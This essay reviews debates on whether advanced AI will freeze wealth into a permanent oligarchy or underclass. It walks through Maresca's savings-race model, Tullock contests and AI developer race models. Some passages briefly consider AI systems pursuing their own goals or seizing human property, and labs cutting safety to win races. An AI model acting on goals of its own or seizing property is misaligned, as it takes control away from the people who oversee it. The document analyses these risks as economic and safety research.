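Borretti says his argument depends on how much political power the rich have, and he thinks they have little. This seems too quick, because the companies that supply a state's weapons and software could make themselves hard to expropriate, at least for some years, and Zvi's worry about large fortunes was that they turn into political power. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) supports Borretti with a historical parallel. Landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital, and within 200 years they were minor players or irrelevant,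 in many countries without any violence. But they lost much of their position to factory owners, so their decline is better evidence that today's rich may own the wrong assets than that ownership will stop mattering.

Guive Assadi, interviewed in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), gives a reason why even very powerful AI systems might not seize human property. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could amend the constitution and would easily win a war. They hold back mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and people who fear seizure stop working and investing. Russia's economy collapsed when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. Assadi argues that AI systems would have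 the same reason not to rob people if they owned property too.

Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI outgrows everything else or if AI systems coordinate so well that they don't need property rules. In January 2026 he put the chance of an explosive burst of AI self-improvement at 5 to 10 percent. The argument also doesn't apply to Borretti's war scenario, in which a human government seizes property and the machines own nothing, so they have no reason to worry that their own property would be taken next.

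*On Owning Galaxies* compares future shareholders with the Aztecs, who had a lot of gold but couldn't stop the Spanish from taking it. In a reply below the essay, Alexander wrote that nobody will get anything if AI pursues its own goals, but he expects property to survive if AI does what its developers intend. In that case, Alexander argued, AI will probably follow a written specification that requires it to serve users and obey the law. The transition may be too short for anyone to replace that law, and the politicians and executives in charge would mostly be rich people who like it as it is. This argument assumes that companies can solve the hard technical problem of making AI do what they intend, and that their leaders won't use the solution to seize power. Several people who replied to Alexander doubted one of these assumptions.

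### Law and democracy without workers

The AI policy researcher Séb Krier disputes the assumption, behind both Borretti's pyramid and the intelligence curse, that law and democracy merely serve owners. If Krier is right, a change in who owns the economy would not by itself decide what courts and parliaments do. Pensions offer limited support for this view. Pensioners do little paid work yet receive a large part of public spending in most rich countries, but this is partly because today's workers vote for pensions they expect to draw.

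Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that markets and democracy are the best way to navigate even a future with transformative AI, and that writers who foresee permanent catastrophe underestimate the institutions that steered liberal societies past earlier predicted crises. Those institutions do have that record, but in every earlier crisis governments needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Krier's side of the debate depends on institutions keeping their authority when governments no longer have that need, which no country has tried.

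Strong institutions would protect a fortune in shares from seizure, but voters could still tax it, as Leicht pointed out. *Inequality <> Democracy <> ASI* (frmsaul, 2026), a LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence, describes a bargain in which voters tolerate inequality because it brings economic growth, which they share in through retirement accounts and mortgage subsidies. Once AI does all the work and allocates all the capital, inequality no longer brings growth, and frmsaul expects voters to turn against it at once. Alexander also thought a democracy would probably tax idle trillionaires. If taxes pushed the return on capital below the economy's growth rate, large fortunes would slowly shrink relative to the rest of the economy.

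### How wide the band of oligarchy is

Scott Alexander (2026), in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, describes oligarchy as a narrow range of outcomes, a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty. Even under oligarchy, he jokes, the worst case is owning a moon in a galaxy that belongs to Dario Amodei, who has pledged to give away part of his wealth.

Many readers disliked the joke, and Alexander restated the argument with numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, as he says it did in the Industrial Revolution, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. Society could then give someone with no savings today's standard of living by redistributing 1 percent of its wealth. After millionfold growth, 0.0001 percent would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent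 through government. Alexander concludes that people need enough savings to get through the transition, but that going from a six-digit to an eight-digit fortune would bring them little except pride, though an oligarch might gain some new options.

This works only if small savers can buy into most of the growth, as Trammell now thinks they probably can. The redistribution also has to reach the people who need it. Laine calculates that if American billionaires gave 1 percent of their wealth to foreigners, that wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold before the gift came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. After Alexander's hundredfold growth, it would be a single payment of about $700 each. An American with a vote and a share of federal spending can be fairly relaxed about hundredfold growth, but a Nigerian without savings would need either far more growth or much larger gifts.

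Alexander also concedes that workers in the first industries to be automated may have a very bad time before the growth arrives. He would not call them a permanent underclass, because their suffering would be temporary, but he agrees that they need savings.

### What an extra million dollars would be worth

Suppose someone has $200,000 in shares and could acquire another $1 million before the transition, and that spending the extra million beforehand would do 1 unit of good. If they hold it instead, it is worth 0 after a catastrophe or if a government or an AI system expropriates it. In broad abundance it might be worth 0.1, because they would already have most of what they want. In a lasting oligarchy it might be worth 10, because the money would grow enormously and little would reach people without wealth. The table combines these values with three sets of beliefs. All the numbers are illustrative,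 not forecasts.

| Outcome | Value of the extra million | If ownership endures | If oligarchy is a narrow band | If ownership fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0 | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Expropriation | 0 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Broad abundance | 0.1 | 35% | 55% | 9% |
| Lasting oligarchy | 10 | 40% | 5% | 1% |
| **Expected value** | | **4.0** | **0.56** | **0.11** |

Holding the million is better than spending it only when the expected value is above 1. Saving hard makes sense for someone who shares Laine's views, but not for someone who shares Alexander's or Borretti's, even though Alexander expects abundance and Borretti expects ruin. Nearly all the expected value comes from the oligarchy row. In the narrow-band column, the advice reverses if the chance of oligarchy rises from 5 to about 9.5 percent and the chance of abundance falls by the same amount.

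One reader of Laine's essay argued that a planner can mostly ignore futures in which everyone soon dies, because savings make no difference there. This is right for choosing between shares and bonds but not between saving and spending, because money spent beforehand does good whatever happens later.

The value of 10 is as uncertain as the probabilities, so two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to race. A person who only wants to live comfortably already has $200,000, which hundredfold growth would turn into $20 million, so the extra million might be worth only 2 even under an oligarchy. The expected value in the first column then falls to 0.84, and even a firm believer in lasting oligarchy should spend the money. For a person who wants as much as possible, the extra million might be worth 100. The three totals then become 40, 5.1 and 1.0, so even someone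 who gives oligarchy a 1 percent chance would roughly break even.

Much of the disagreement is about this number, though the participants seldom say so. Alexander is mostly talking about absolute wealth, or what a person can buy. A reader of Laine's essay who agreed with Alexander asked what anyone could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one. Another answered that twice the resources might buy twice as long a life. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) develops that answer. It argues that extra mansions soon stop adding value but extra years of life may not, and that a very advanced civilisation could turn energy into years almost without limit. On that view, someone with a thousandth of a neighbour's wealth lives about a thousandth as long, even if both live for an extremely long time.

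Relative wealth also matters to people who want influence, but an extra million dollars would barely increase theirs. The world's wealth is about $500 trillion, so a million dollars is one part in 500 million. It could greatly improve one person's life in some futures, but it would give them no say in how an oligarchy ran the world. Laine wrote that it would be sad if anyone took a job in quantitative finance because of the essay. Laine later complained that readers kept discussing savings when the essay was about power, and admitted that opening with a remark about money had been misleading.

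*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* responds to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended plan in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In the plan's epilogue, people can sell their claims to distant galaxies, and those who were rich before AGI end up with many of them. *Contra* objects that people who expect wealth to freeze on a certain date will take reckless bets before then and oppose any safety measure that might delay their payday. It proposes banning the sale of galaxy claims, and cites post-Soviet Russia, where citizens received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and control passed to a few owners within a decade. It would also leave most of space unallocated, for later generations to compete for. If people trusted either rule to last, they would have much less reason to get rich before AGI arrives.

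## Maresca's model of a race to save

If people expect relative wealth to freeze on a certain date, each has a reason to save more beforehand, even if they know that everyone else will do the same. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca, a PhD student at New York University, modelled how this would affect saving and interest rates. Maresca started from a standard model of economic growth and added a rule that when AI replaces workers, richer households get more of the AI labour. Households in the model then save about 80 percent of what the economy produces, though none gets ahead of the others, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent before AI has arrived.

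### A contest between two households

A smaller example contains most of the logic. Two households think there is a one-in-two chance that AI will create a pool of income worth 200, so the pool's expected value is 100. If it arrives, they will split it in proportion to what each has saved. If one household saves x and the other saves y, the first can expect to end up with

100 × x/(x + y) − x

Assume that both are risk-neutral, which means they care only about this expected amount, and that whatever they save is gone.

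If each household saves 1, each expects half of the pool and comes out 49 ahead. If one then raises its saving to 9, it gets nine tenths of the pool and comes out 81 ahead. The other household's best reply is to save 21, and the first household's best reply to that is to save about 25. The escalation stops when both save 25, because saving one more unit then raises expected income by only one unit. Each household still gets half of the pool but comes out only 25 ahead.

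Suppose each household must save either 10 or 25. The table shows how much a household can expect to end up with.

| | Other household saves 10 | Other household saves 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Save 10** | 40 | 19 |
| **Save 25** | 46 | 25 |

Saving 25 is better whatever the other household does, so both save 25 and end up with 25 each when they could have had 40 each, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the households can choose how much to save, the best choice for each depends on what the other saves, so Maresca's description of the larger model as "a form of prisoner's dilemma" is about right.

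Economists call this game a Tullock contest, and they often raise each player's spending to some power before working out the shares. If the two households split the pool according to the squares of their savings, each saves 50 to win 50 and gains nothing. With a power above 2, the same calculation would have each household save more than 50 to win 50, which neither would do. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) showed that such a contest still has an equilibrium, but the players choose at random how much to spend. The two-household example is therefore a poor guide to contests in which small differences in wealth decide who gets almost all of the pool.

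The two-household example also differs from Maresca's model in that the households lose whatever they save. In the model, savings become productive capital that the household still owns. Getting savings back doesn't necessarily reduce what households lose. If each household in the example got back half of what it saved, it would save 50 instead of 25 and still have a net loss of 25.

### Households, firms and an uncertain date

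Maresca's economy has many identical households. Each year, a household earns income from its work and assets and divides it between spending, capital and bonds, which are loans to other households. Households care about their spending in all future years but give each year 1 percent less weight than the year before, so the discount factor, β, is 0.99. In the main results, a 1 percent rise in spending adds the same satisfaction whether a household is rich or poor.

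Firms produce output Y from capital K, labour L and productivity A:

Y = K^0.36 × (AL)^0.64

Maresca uses the earlier production function with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) set to 1, so capital gets 36 percent of income and labour 64 percent, however much capital there is. Unlike Trammell and Patel, Maresca keeps these shares fixed even after the transition, but AI then does all the work, and its wages go to the households that control it. When AI arrives, the total amount of labour does not change, but productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year.

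Nobody in the model knows when transformative AI will arrive. Maresca uses two sets of probabilities, one based on forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. The fitted curves are based on the assumption that transformative AI requires an unknown number of breakthroughs, with some chance of one each month. If it hasn't arrived within 60 years, it never arrives in the model. All households believe the same forecast. After each year without transformative AI, they shift the probability they had given that year to later years and to the possibility that it never arrives.

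### How much relative wealth counts

On the day AI arrives, each household receives AI labour according to its wealth:

household i's AI labour = (k_i/K)^λ ÷ average of (k_j/K)^λ over all households

Here k_i is the household's capital and K is the average household's capital. A result of 1 means the household gets an average amount of AI labour. The exponent λ, the wealth sensitivity, sets how strongly relative wealth determines a household's share. The allocation is permanent. Maresca doesn't specify whether the rich would get their larger share through markets or politics.

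The couple with $100,000 in shares and their neighbours with $2 million show what different values of λ mean.

| λ | Neighbours' AI labour, relative to the couple's | AI labour the neighbours gain from an extra dollar, relative to the couple's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | neither gains any |
| 1 | 20 times | the same |
| 2 | 400 times | 20 times |
| 4 | 160,000 times | 8,000 times |

When λ is 0, a household's wealth doesn't affect how much AI labour it gets. The effect is the same as if the government gave every household an AI worker that earned what its human workers used to earn. When λ is 1, Maresca's baseline, a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more AI labour. Maresca thinks the true value could be well above 1, because control of AI may be concentrated among the very richest.

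A high λ mostly gives the rich a reason to race each other. When λ is 4, the couple could double their savings, get 16 times as much AI labour, and still have only a ten-thousandth as much of it as the neighbours. A family with little wealth has the strongest reason to save when λ is moderate.

In an ordinary market, someone who wants more AI labour has to pay its owner. Under Maresca's rule, households with more capital receive more of it for free, and others get correspondingly less without compensation. Maresca calls the result a "zero-sum contest for control over AI resources". If people could buy claims on future AI labour at a market price, the price would rise until the claims were no better than other investments, and much of the reason to race would disappear. The model therefore fits best where wealth brings advantages that aren't openly for sale, such as political influence or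 access to a private funding round.

Before the transition, households respond to the λ they expect, so a trusted promise to share AI labour equally would end the race even if AI were certain to take every job.

### Why an extra dollar of capital is worth more than it earns

Suppose a household spends one dollar less this year and buys capital with it. It gives up the satisfaction the dollar would have bought, u′(c₀), where c₀ is this year's consumption and u′ is the value of one more dollar of spending. Next year it has the dollar plus the return on capital, r_K. If AI arrives next year, which has probability p, the household also gets more AI labour for good. It keeps saving until the gain from another dollar equals the cost. Economists call this condition an Euler equation:

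u′(c₀) = β × E[(1 + r_K) × u′(c₁)] + S

E is the average over the two cases in which AI does or doesn't arrive next year. S is the strategic premium, the extra value of owning capital because it secures a larger share of AI labour later:

S = p × (λ/k₁) × [β × w₁ × u′(c₁*) + β² × w₂ × u′(c₂*) + …]

The term λ/k₁ comes from the share rule. If households start out equally rich, one that adds 1 percent to its capital gets about λ percent more AI labour, so one more dollar brings it λ/k₁ more units. Each unit earns the wage w every year. The sum in brackets is what those future wages are worth to the household, and the stars mark its consumption after AI arrives. If λ or p is 0, the premium disappears and the equation becomes the ordinary one for saving.

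The premium can be large even when AI is unlikely to arrive soon. Suppose λ is 1, every household has $500,000 of capital and spends $50,000 a year, and AI has a 1 percent chance of arriving next year. A household that adds $5,000 to its capital, or 1 percent, would control 1 percent more AI labour than the others. After the transition in the model, income from AI labour roughly equals consumption, so the household could spend about 1 percent more every year. With β at 0.99, all future years together count about 99 times as much as the present one. A 1 percent chance of spending 1 percent more in all those years is therefore worth about $500 of spending today. That is a return of about 10 percent on the extra $5,000, on top of what the capital earns.

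This calculation depends heavily on how patient households are. If β were 0.96, the future would have 24 times the weight of the present, and the additional return would fall from about 10 percent to 2.4 percent. Maresca calls the parameter values standard, but a β of 0.99 and depreciation of 2.5 percent are the usual values for quarterly models. Maresca's model is annual, so its households are unusually patient and their capital lasts unusually long. A dollar of capital bought five years before AI arrives is still worth 88 cents if it loses 2.5 percent a year. At the 30 percent that Albrecht considered plausible for AI hardware, it is worth 17 cents, so buying early would do little to improve a household's position when AI arrives.

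### Why lenders would want more than capital earns

Only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour. A household that lends its money gets interest but gives up the strategic premium, so the Euler equation for bonds has no S:

u′(c₀) = β × (1 + r_B) × E[u′(c₁)]

Here r_B is the interest rate. A household must be equally willing to buy another dollar of capital or another dollar of bonds, so the right-hand sides of the two equations have to be equal, which gives

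r_B × E[u′(c₁)] = E[r_K × u′(c₁)] + S/β

(Maresca's version leaves out the division by β, which changes the premium by about 1 percent.) If capital returns 2 percent and the strategic premium adds 10 percentage points, nobody will lend for less than about 12 percent. If the interest rate were lower, every household would want to borrow as much as it could to buy capital. Since all households are identical, nobody ends up borrowing or lending, so the interest rate must be the one at which nobody wants to.

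Saving also lowers the return on capital, and in ordinary models the interest rate falls with it. In Maresca's model the two diverge, and households accept a low return on their capital because it may bring them AI labour.

All this saving changes nobody's share. Identical households make identical choices, so each one's capital always equals the average, and the share rule gives each household one unit of AI labour whatever λ is. But a household that alone saved less would have less AI labour forever, so none can safely stop. They would all be better off if they could agree to save only what faster growth alone would justify.

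The households own more capital than they otherwise would. That makes the economy more productive later, even if AI never arrives, so they recover part of what they give up. They still lose because they have to consume less than they would have chosen to while they are comparatively poor.

The rise in interest rates depends on the assumption that bonds don't count towards a household's share of AI labour. If they did, a dollar in bonds would carry the same strategic premium as a dollar of capital, and r_B would no longer have to exceed r_K. Households would still save much more, which would still push down the return on capital, and the interest rate would fall with it.

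AI shares would plausibly secure a larger claim on AI income than government bonds would, but the model has only one kind of capital, so a shoe factory counts as much as a data centre. Real investors would have to guess which assets matter, and many would guess wrong. In a later Maresca paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), households differ from one another and the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. According to The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher*, Maresca thinks the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

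### Interest rates of 16 percent and savings of 80 percent

Maresca calculated interest rates for each forecast and four values of λ. The table gives the rates for the first year, before AI has arrived. The model has no inflation, so these are real rates.

| λ | Cotra, one-year | Cotra, thirty-year | Metaculus, one-year | Metaculus, thirty-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
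| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

With λ at 0, households expect much faster growth but have no reason to compete. One-year rates are close to the roughly 3 percent they would be if nobody expected AI. Thirty-year rates are higher, because AI is much more likely to arrive within thirty years than within one. This version is equivalent to a 2024 model by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish with the risk of catastrophe removed. Under the Metaculus forecast, the race to save adds about 13 percentage points to the one-year rate and 7 to the thirty-year rate.

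AI is more likely to arrive in the next few years under the Metaculus forecast than under Cotra's. Under the Metaculus forecast, one-year interest rates are very high for the first five years and then decline. Under Cotra's, they rise more gradually and later fall a little. Maresca writes that if AI arrives, rates soon settle at about 35 percent, but the paper's formula gives about 31 percent.

Raising λ from 0 to 1 has a much larger effect than raising it from 1 to 4, probably because households at λ = 1 have already cut their spending to about a fifth of output, and each further cut hurts more than the last. The results for λ = 2 and λ = 4 are also less secure. Maresca looks for a path on which no household would gain by saving slightly more or less. But when λ is above 1, a household that got far ahead of the others would gain AI labour faster than it gained wealth, so a household might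 benefit from a large change in saving even though it wouldn't benefit from a small one.

The savings rate of about 80 percent is the model's least plausible result. The couple with an income of $100,000 would live on $20,000. Saving stays high for a long time under Cotra's forecast and falls faster under the Metaculus forecast. Without the competition, households would expect to be much richer later, so they would run down their capital and consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years.

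Maresca accepts that the savings rates are extreme and expects real people to respond less, but thinks the main insight still holds, which is that competition for AI labour can raise saving and interest rates together. That is fair for the direction of the effect under the model's rules, but it doesn't justify the size, because the interest rates and the savings rate come from the same equations. With this kind of utility, a one-year rate of 9.85 percent means that households expect their consumption to grow by nearly 9 percent in a year, and a rate of 16.34 percent means about 15 percent. Households can expect such fast growth largely because they have cut their consumption so far. If nobody will live on a fifth of their income, there is no good reason to expect interest rates of 10 or 16 percent either.

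### When households are not alike

The households in Maresca's model always have the same wealth as one another. The model therefore can't show whether a savings race would widen the gap between rich and poor, or who would fall into an underclass. Maresca lists unequal starting wealth as a subject for future research.

The share rule alone would produce extreme inequality if applied to the real distribution of wealth, even if nobody saved an extra dollar beforehand. If company shares were the capital that counted and λ were 1, the poorer half of Americans would get 1 percent of the AI labour, the same as their part of household shareholdings in Trammell and Patel's figures. It is harder to say what a race to save would add, since the neighbours could save 80 percent of their income far more easily than the couple could.

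*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models households that differ in wealth and skill and can't insure themselves against losing their skilled position. Automation creates profits for firms by reducing the labor they pay for, and a household that owns part of those profits can gain overall even if its wages fall. In one scenario, AI displaces a lot of low-skilled work, makes it harder for people to move into skilled work, and wears out older capital faster, while its profits go to few owners. Consumption and the capital stock both end up lower than without automation. In another scenario, with larger productivity gains and broader ownership, both end up higher.

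These scenarios use assumed values for several important quantities, so they are illustrations and not forecasts. They show that automation could leave a society with less capital, which doesn't happen in Maresca's race. Bayraktar's model also includes inequality, which Maresca's lacks, but it compares economies that have already settled down after automation. Its households don't prepare for automation years in advance, so there is no race to save.

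Access to capital may also be unequal. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models ordinary households that can't buy private AI companies, so they buy listed AI stocks as partial insurance against losing income to AI. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, specified the model, and AI agents wrote the paper except for its preface. In the main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so that household consumes a quarter less. Listed AI companies pay a larger share of all dividends after the advance, so their stocks pay off when households most need the money. If such an advance has a 1 percent chance each period, AI stocks cost roughly twice as much relative to their dividends as other stocks.

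A household in Chen's model buys AI shares to protect its own living standards, and gains nothing from being richer than its neighbours. Worried people might therefore pay a lot for AI shares even if relative wealth made no difference to their future, so high share prices wouldn't by themselves show that a savings race was under way. Chen also finds that a household might rationally want to block AI development that would probably benefit it, because it couldn't insure itself against the bad outcome. Chen notes that this result holds only if the risk of extinction is left out.

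Maresca's model does not include the risk of catastrophe. Adding extinction risk would weaken the motive to save, as it weakens the motive to buy AI shares in Chen's model.

### If saving builds more AI labour

The total amount of AI labour in Maresca's model is fixed, so one household can have more only if another has less. Maresca chose this deliberately to separate the effect of redistributing wages from the effect of faster growth. But AI workers run on chips, and people can build more chips. If the couple's savings helped pay for a data centre, they would increase the total amount of AI labour as well as the couple's share, and the race would be less wasteful than it looks in the model. Maresca acknowledges that AI labour could instead be modelled as something people accumulate through investment, but left that version out because it would make the model much more complicated.

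Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat it that way. In their model, artificial labour does the work of people, but its owners can expand it by investing, as they can with machines. Workers, owners of capital and owners of artificial labour each save a fixed share of their income, and these savings pay for further automation. Very fast automation can undermine itself by reducing wages, and with them some of the savings that fund it. "Breakaway" is their term for the point at which saving from capital and artificial labour income is enough to finance further automation without workers' savings.

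More artificial labour always adds to the savings that can pay for breakaway. Total wages fall if it replaces workers very easily and rise if it replaces them less easily. Even close to full automation, pay in the few remaining jobs could rise while total wages fell.

In Edhan and Hellman's model, saving builds the artificial labour that the economy will use, which it can't do in Maresca's. Before breakaway, workers who save help to finance the machines that may replace them. Edhan and Hellman find that a forward-looking investor may start relying less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, because wages are going to shrink. Their savers don't compete, however, because each group saves a fixed fraction of its income whatever it expects to happen, and nobody's later share depends on being richer than others at a particular moment.

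A model that combined the two would have to let households compete for AI labour while their savings created more of it. The outcome would depend on how much of each extra dollar funded new AI capacity and how much bid up the price of existing shares. Buying existing shares from another household adds no AI labour directly, although a higher share price can make it cheaper for a company to raise money and build more.

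### A forecast that everyone shares and nobody can change

All households in Maresca's model believe forecasts by people who follow AI closely. Maresca notes that the average household probably believes something very different and may expect no great change. The results therefore describe what would happen if everyone believed these forecasts, and they are not evidence that households are racing to save now.

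Maresca's conclusion that nobody gains on anyone else also requires everyone to agree about the forecasts. If only some people believed them, the believers would want to borrow to buy capital, and sceptics would be happy to lend to them at what seemed a generous rate. Interest rates would rise by less than in the table as long as the sceptics had plenty to lend. If AI then arrived, the believers would have a larger share of the AI labour and the sceptics a smaller one. If it didn't, the believers would have paid a lot of interest on capital that earned them little.

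In the model, nothing households do, including how much they save, affects when AI might arrive. In reality, some of their savings would probably pay for research and data centres, which could bring AI sooner. Maresca recognises this link and suggests it could be strongest when λ is high, because wealthy people would then expect to gain most from automation.

Faster arrival could leave savers better or worse off. They would spend fewer years cutting back if AI were safe and its benefits reached most people, but if AI were dangerous, their saving would also bring the danger closer and might leave less time for precautions. Maresca's model can't be used to compare these cases because it fixes the arrival date in advance and includes no risk of catastrophe from AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) lets the arrival date depend on how much research competing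 AI companies choose to do, but these companies compete for a commercial prize, and the model leaves out household saving.

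## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model of a race between developers

The households in Maresca's model compete by saving, and nothing they do affects how safe AI will be. Companies that build AI compete partly on speed, and precautions slow them down. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a race could end in disaster. It was a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2016. The model has no wages or shares, but it includes a number for how much a team minds losing, which a fear of permanent exclusion would raise.

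### How cutting corners wins

In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 for no precautions and 1 for complete safety. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If s is the winner's level of safety, its AI works and makes a profit with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

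A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, know each other's capabilities, and have an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.2. The trailing team could beat that with a safety level just under 0.4, which would be worth almost 0.4 to it. Staying behind would be worth only 0.3, because the leader would succeed 60 percent of the time and the trailing team values the leader's success at half as much as its own. The trailing team would therefore overtake, so the leader has to choose a lower safety level. If the leader chooses 0.4, the trailing team would have to go below 0.2 to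 win, and it would gain nothing by doing so. The leader therefore settles at 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 percent if enmity is 1 and zero if enmity is 0.2 or less. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the leader's safety level depends only on the trailing team's. A leader that barely minded losing would still run an 80 percent risk with that lead if its rival's enmity were 1.

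### How exclusion raises enmity

Enmity compares three outcomes:

e = (value of winning − value of a rival's safe win) ÷ (value of winning − value of a disaster)

If a company values winning at 100, a rival's safe win at 50 and a disaster at 0, its enmity is 0.5. If the value of winning rises to 1,000 and the value of a rival's safe win stays at 50, enmity rises to 0.95. If both values grow tenfold, enmity stays at 0.5. A larger prize therefore makes this race more dangerous only if it widens the gap between winning and losing relative to the gap between winning and disaster.

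People who believe that losers will be shut out for good have high enmity, because they see a rival's safe win as nearly as bad as a disaster. Scott Alexander's view, that even people without great fortunes would probably live very well, implies low enmity. But the people who run frontier labs are mostly rich already and would not join an underclass if they lost. If their enmity is high, it more likely comes from a desire for power or distrust of their rivals. Fear of joining the underclass could still affect them indirectly, through employees and investors whose fortunes depend on one company winning.

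### Rivals, skill and information

The table gives the chance of disaster according to the paper's formulas, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities. A higher µ means that differences in capability are larger compared with what a team can gain by cutting corners.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
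| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity and a greater role for skill both reduce the risk in every column. Adding teams usually increases it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of five.

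In the model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A real company could be in this position even if it knows how many engineers and chips it has, because it may not know how hard advanced AI is to build. When every team knows all the capabilities, the danger comes from close races, in which a small cut in safety is enough to change the winner.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging teams. They are more cautious about secrecy, which might reduce the danger in some races but would also make it harder for teams to trust one another.

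### Whether a worse disaster would slow the race

The teams in this model are more careful when they consider a disaster worse. For the company that values winning at 100 and losing at 50, lowering the value of a disaster from 0 to −100 reduces enmity from 0.5 to 0.25. In the two-team race with µ at 1 and public capabilities, that change lowers the average risk from 42 to 23 percent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, two players decide when to deploy an AI worth V, at a cost of I. The AI is safe with probability π. Otherwise it causes a disaster in which each player loses D. The player that deploys second gets a share S of the prize.

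Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Deploying second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Suppose the loser gets nothing, the AI has an even chance of being safe, and deployment costs 10. Each player then prefers to go first once the AI is worth more than 20, whether the loss from a disaster would be 100 or a million. But if that loss would be 100, the leader expects a net gain from deploying only when the AI is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect to lose by it.

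The result depends on the assumption that a player who holds back does not reduce the risk, because the rival immediately deploys something just as risky. If holding back made disaster even slightly less likely, the disaster terms would differ and the size of the disaster would matter.

The terms also differ if a player thinks it is safer than its rival, but then the prospect of a worse disaster speeds up the race. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, a player that puts its own chance of a safe outcome at 60 percent and its rival's at 50 percent gains an extra 10 from going first. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Such reasoning would give a lab a reason to race even if nobody there cared about getting rich.

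*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which one firm's restraint can change what its rival does. Two firms choose their speed at every moment and can see each other's progress. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster begins when the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of that research. A disaster ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, firms that start level can't sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. When the risk is high, restraint is an equilibrium but racing at all times is not, because a firm could do better by changing its own plan. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are possible, and the firms can end up racing even though both would prefer not to.

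Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research advances half as fast as the firms can. If the hazard rate is constant above the safety threshold, restraint becomes possible when that rate reaches 0.5, and constant racing stops being an equilibrium when it exceeds 1. If a rival's progress instead lowers profits at a rate of 1.5, restraint becomes possible at a hazard rate of 0.25, because a race would be worth less to both firms and the threat of one would deter them more. Disliking a rival's success can therefore support caution, which it never does in the Armstrong model.

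This works only if the firms can see each other's models. If they keep new models secret, one can build a lead before the other reacts, and at intermediate levels of risk restraint survives only when that delay is short. Openness therefore helps here, but it usually hurts in the Armstrong model, where teams choose once and can't respond to each other. Labs do respond to each other, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better, but they can't easily see each other's unreleased models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy, which would make restraint harder.

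### Uncertain leads and smaller prizes

The first team to finish may not win everything. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that several developers might reach advanced AI at about the same time, or that espionage and independent discovery might prevent anyone from monopolising it.

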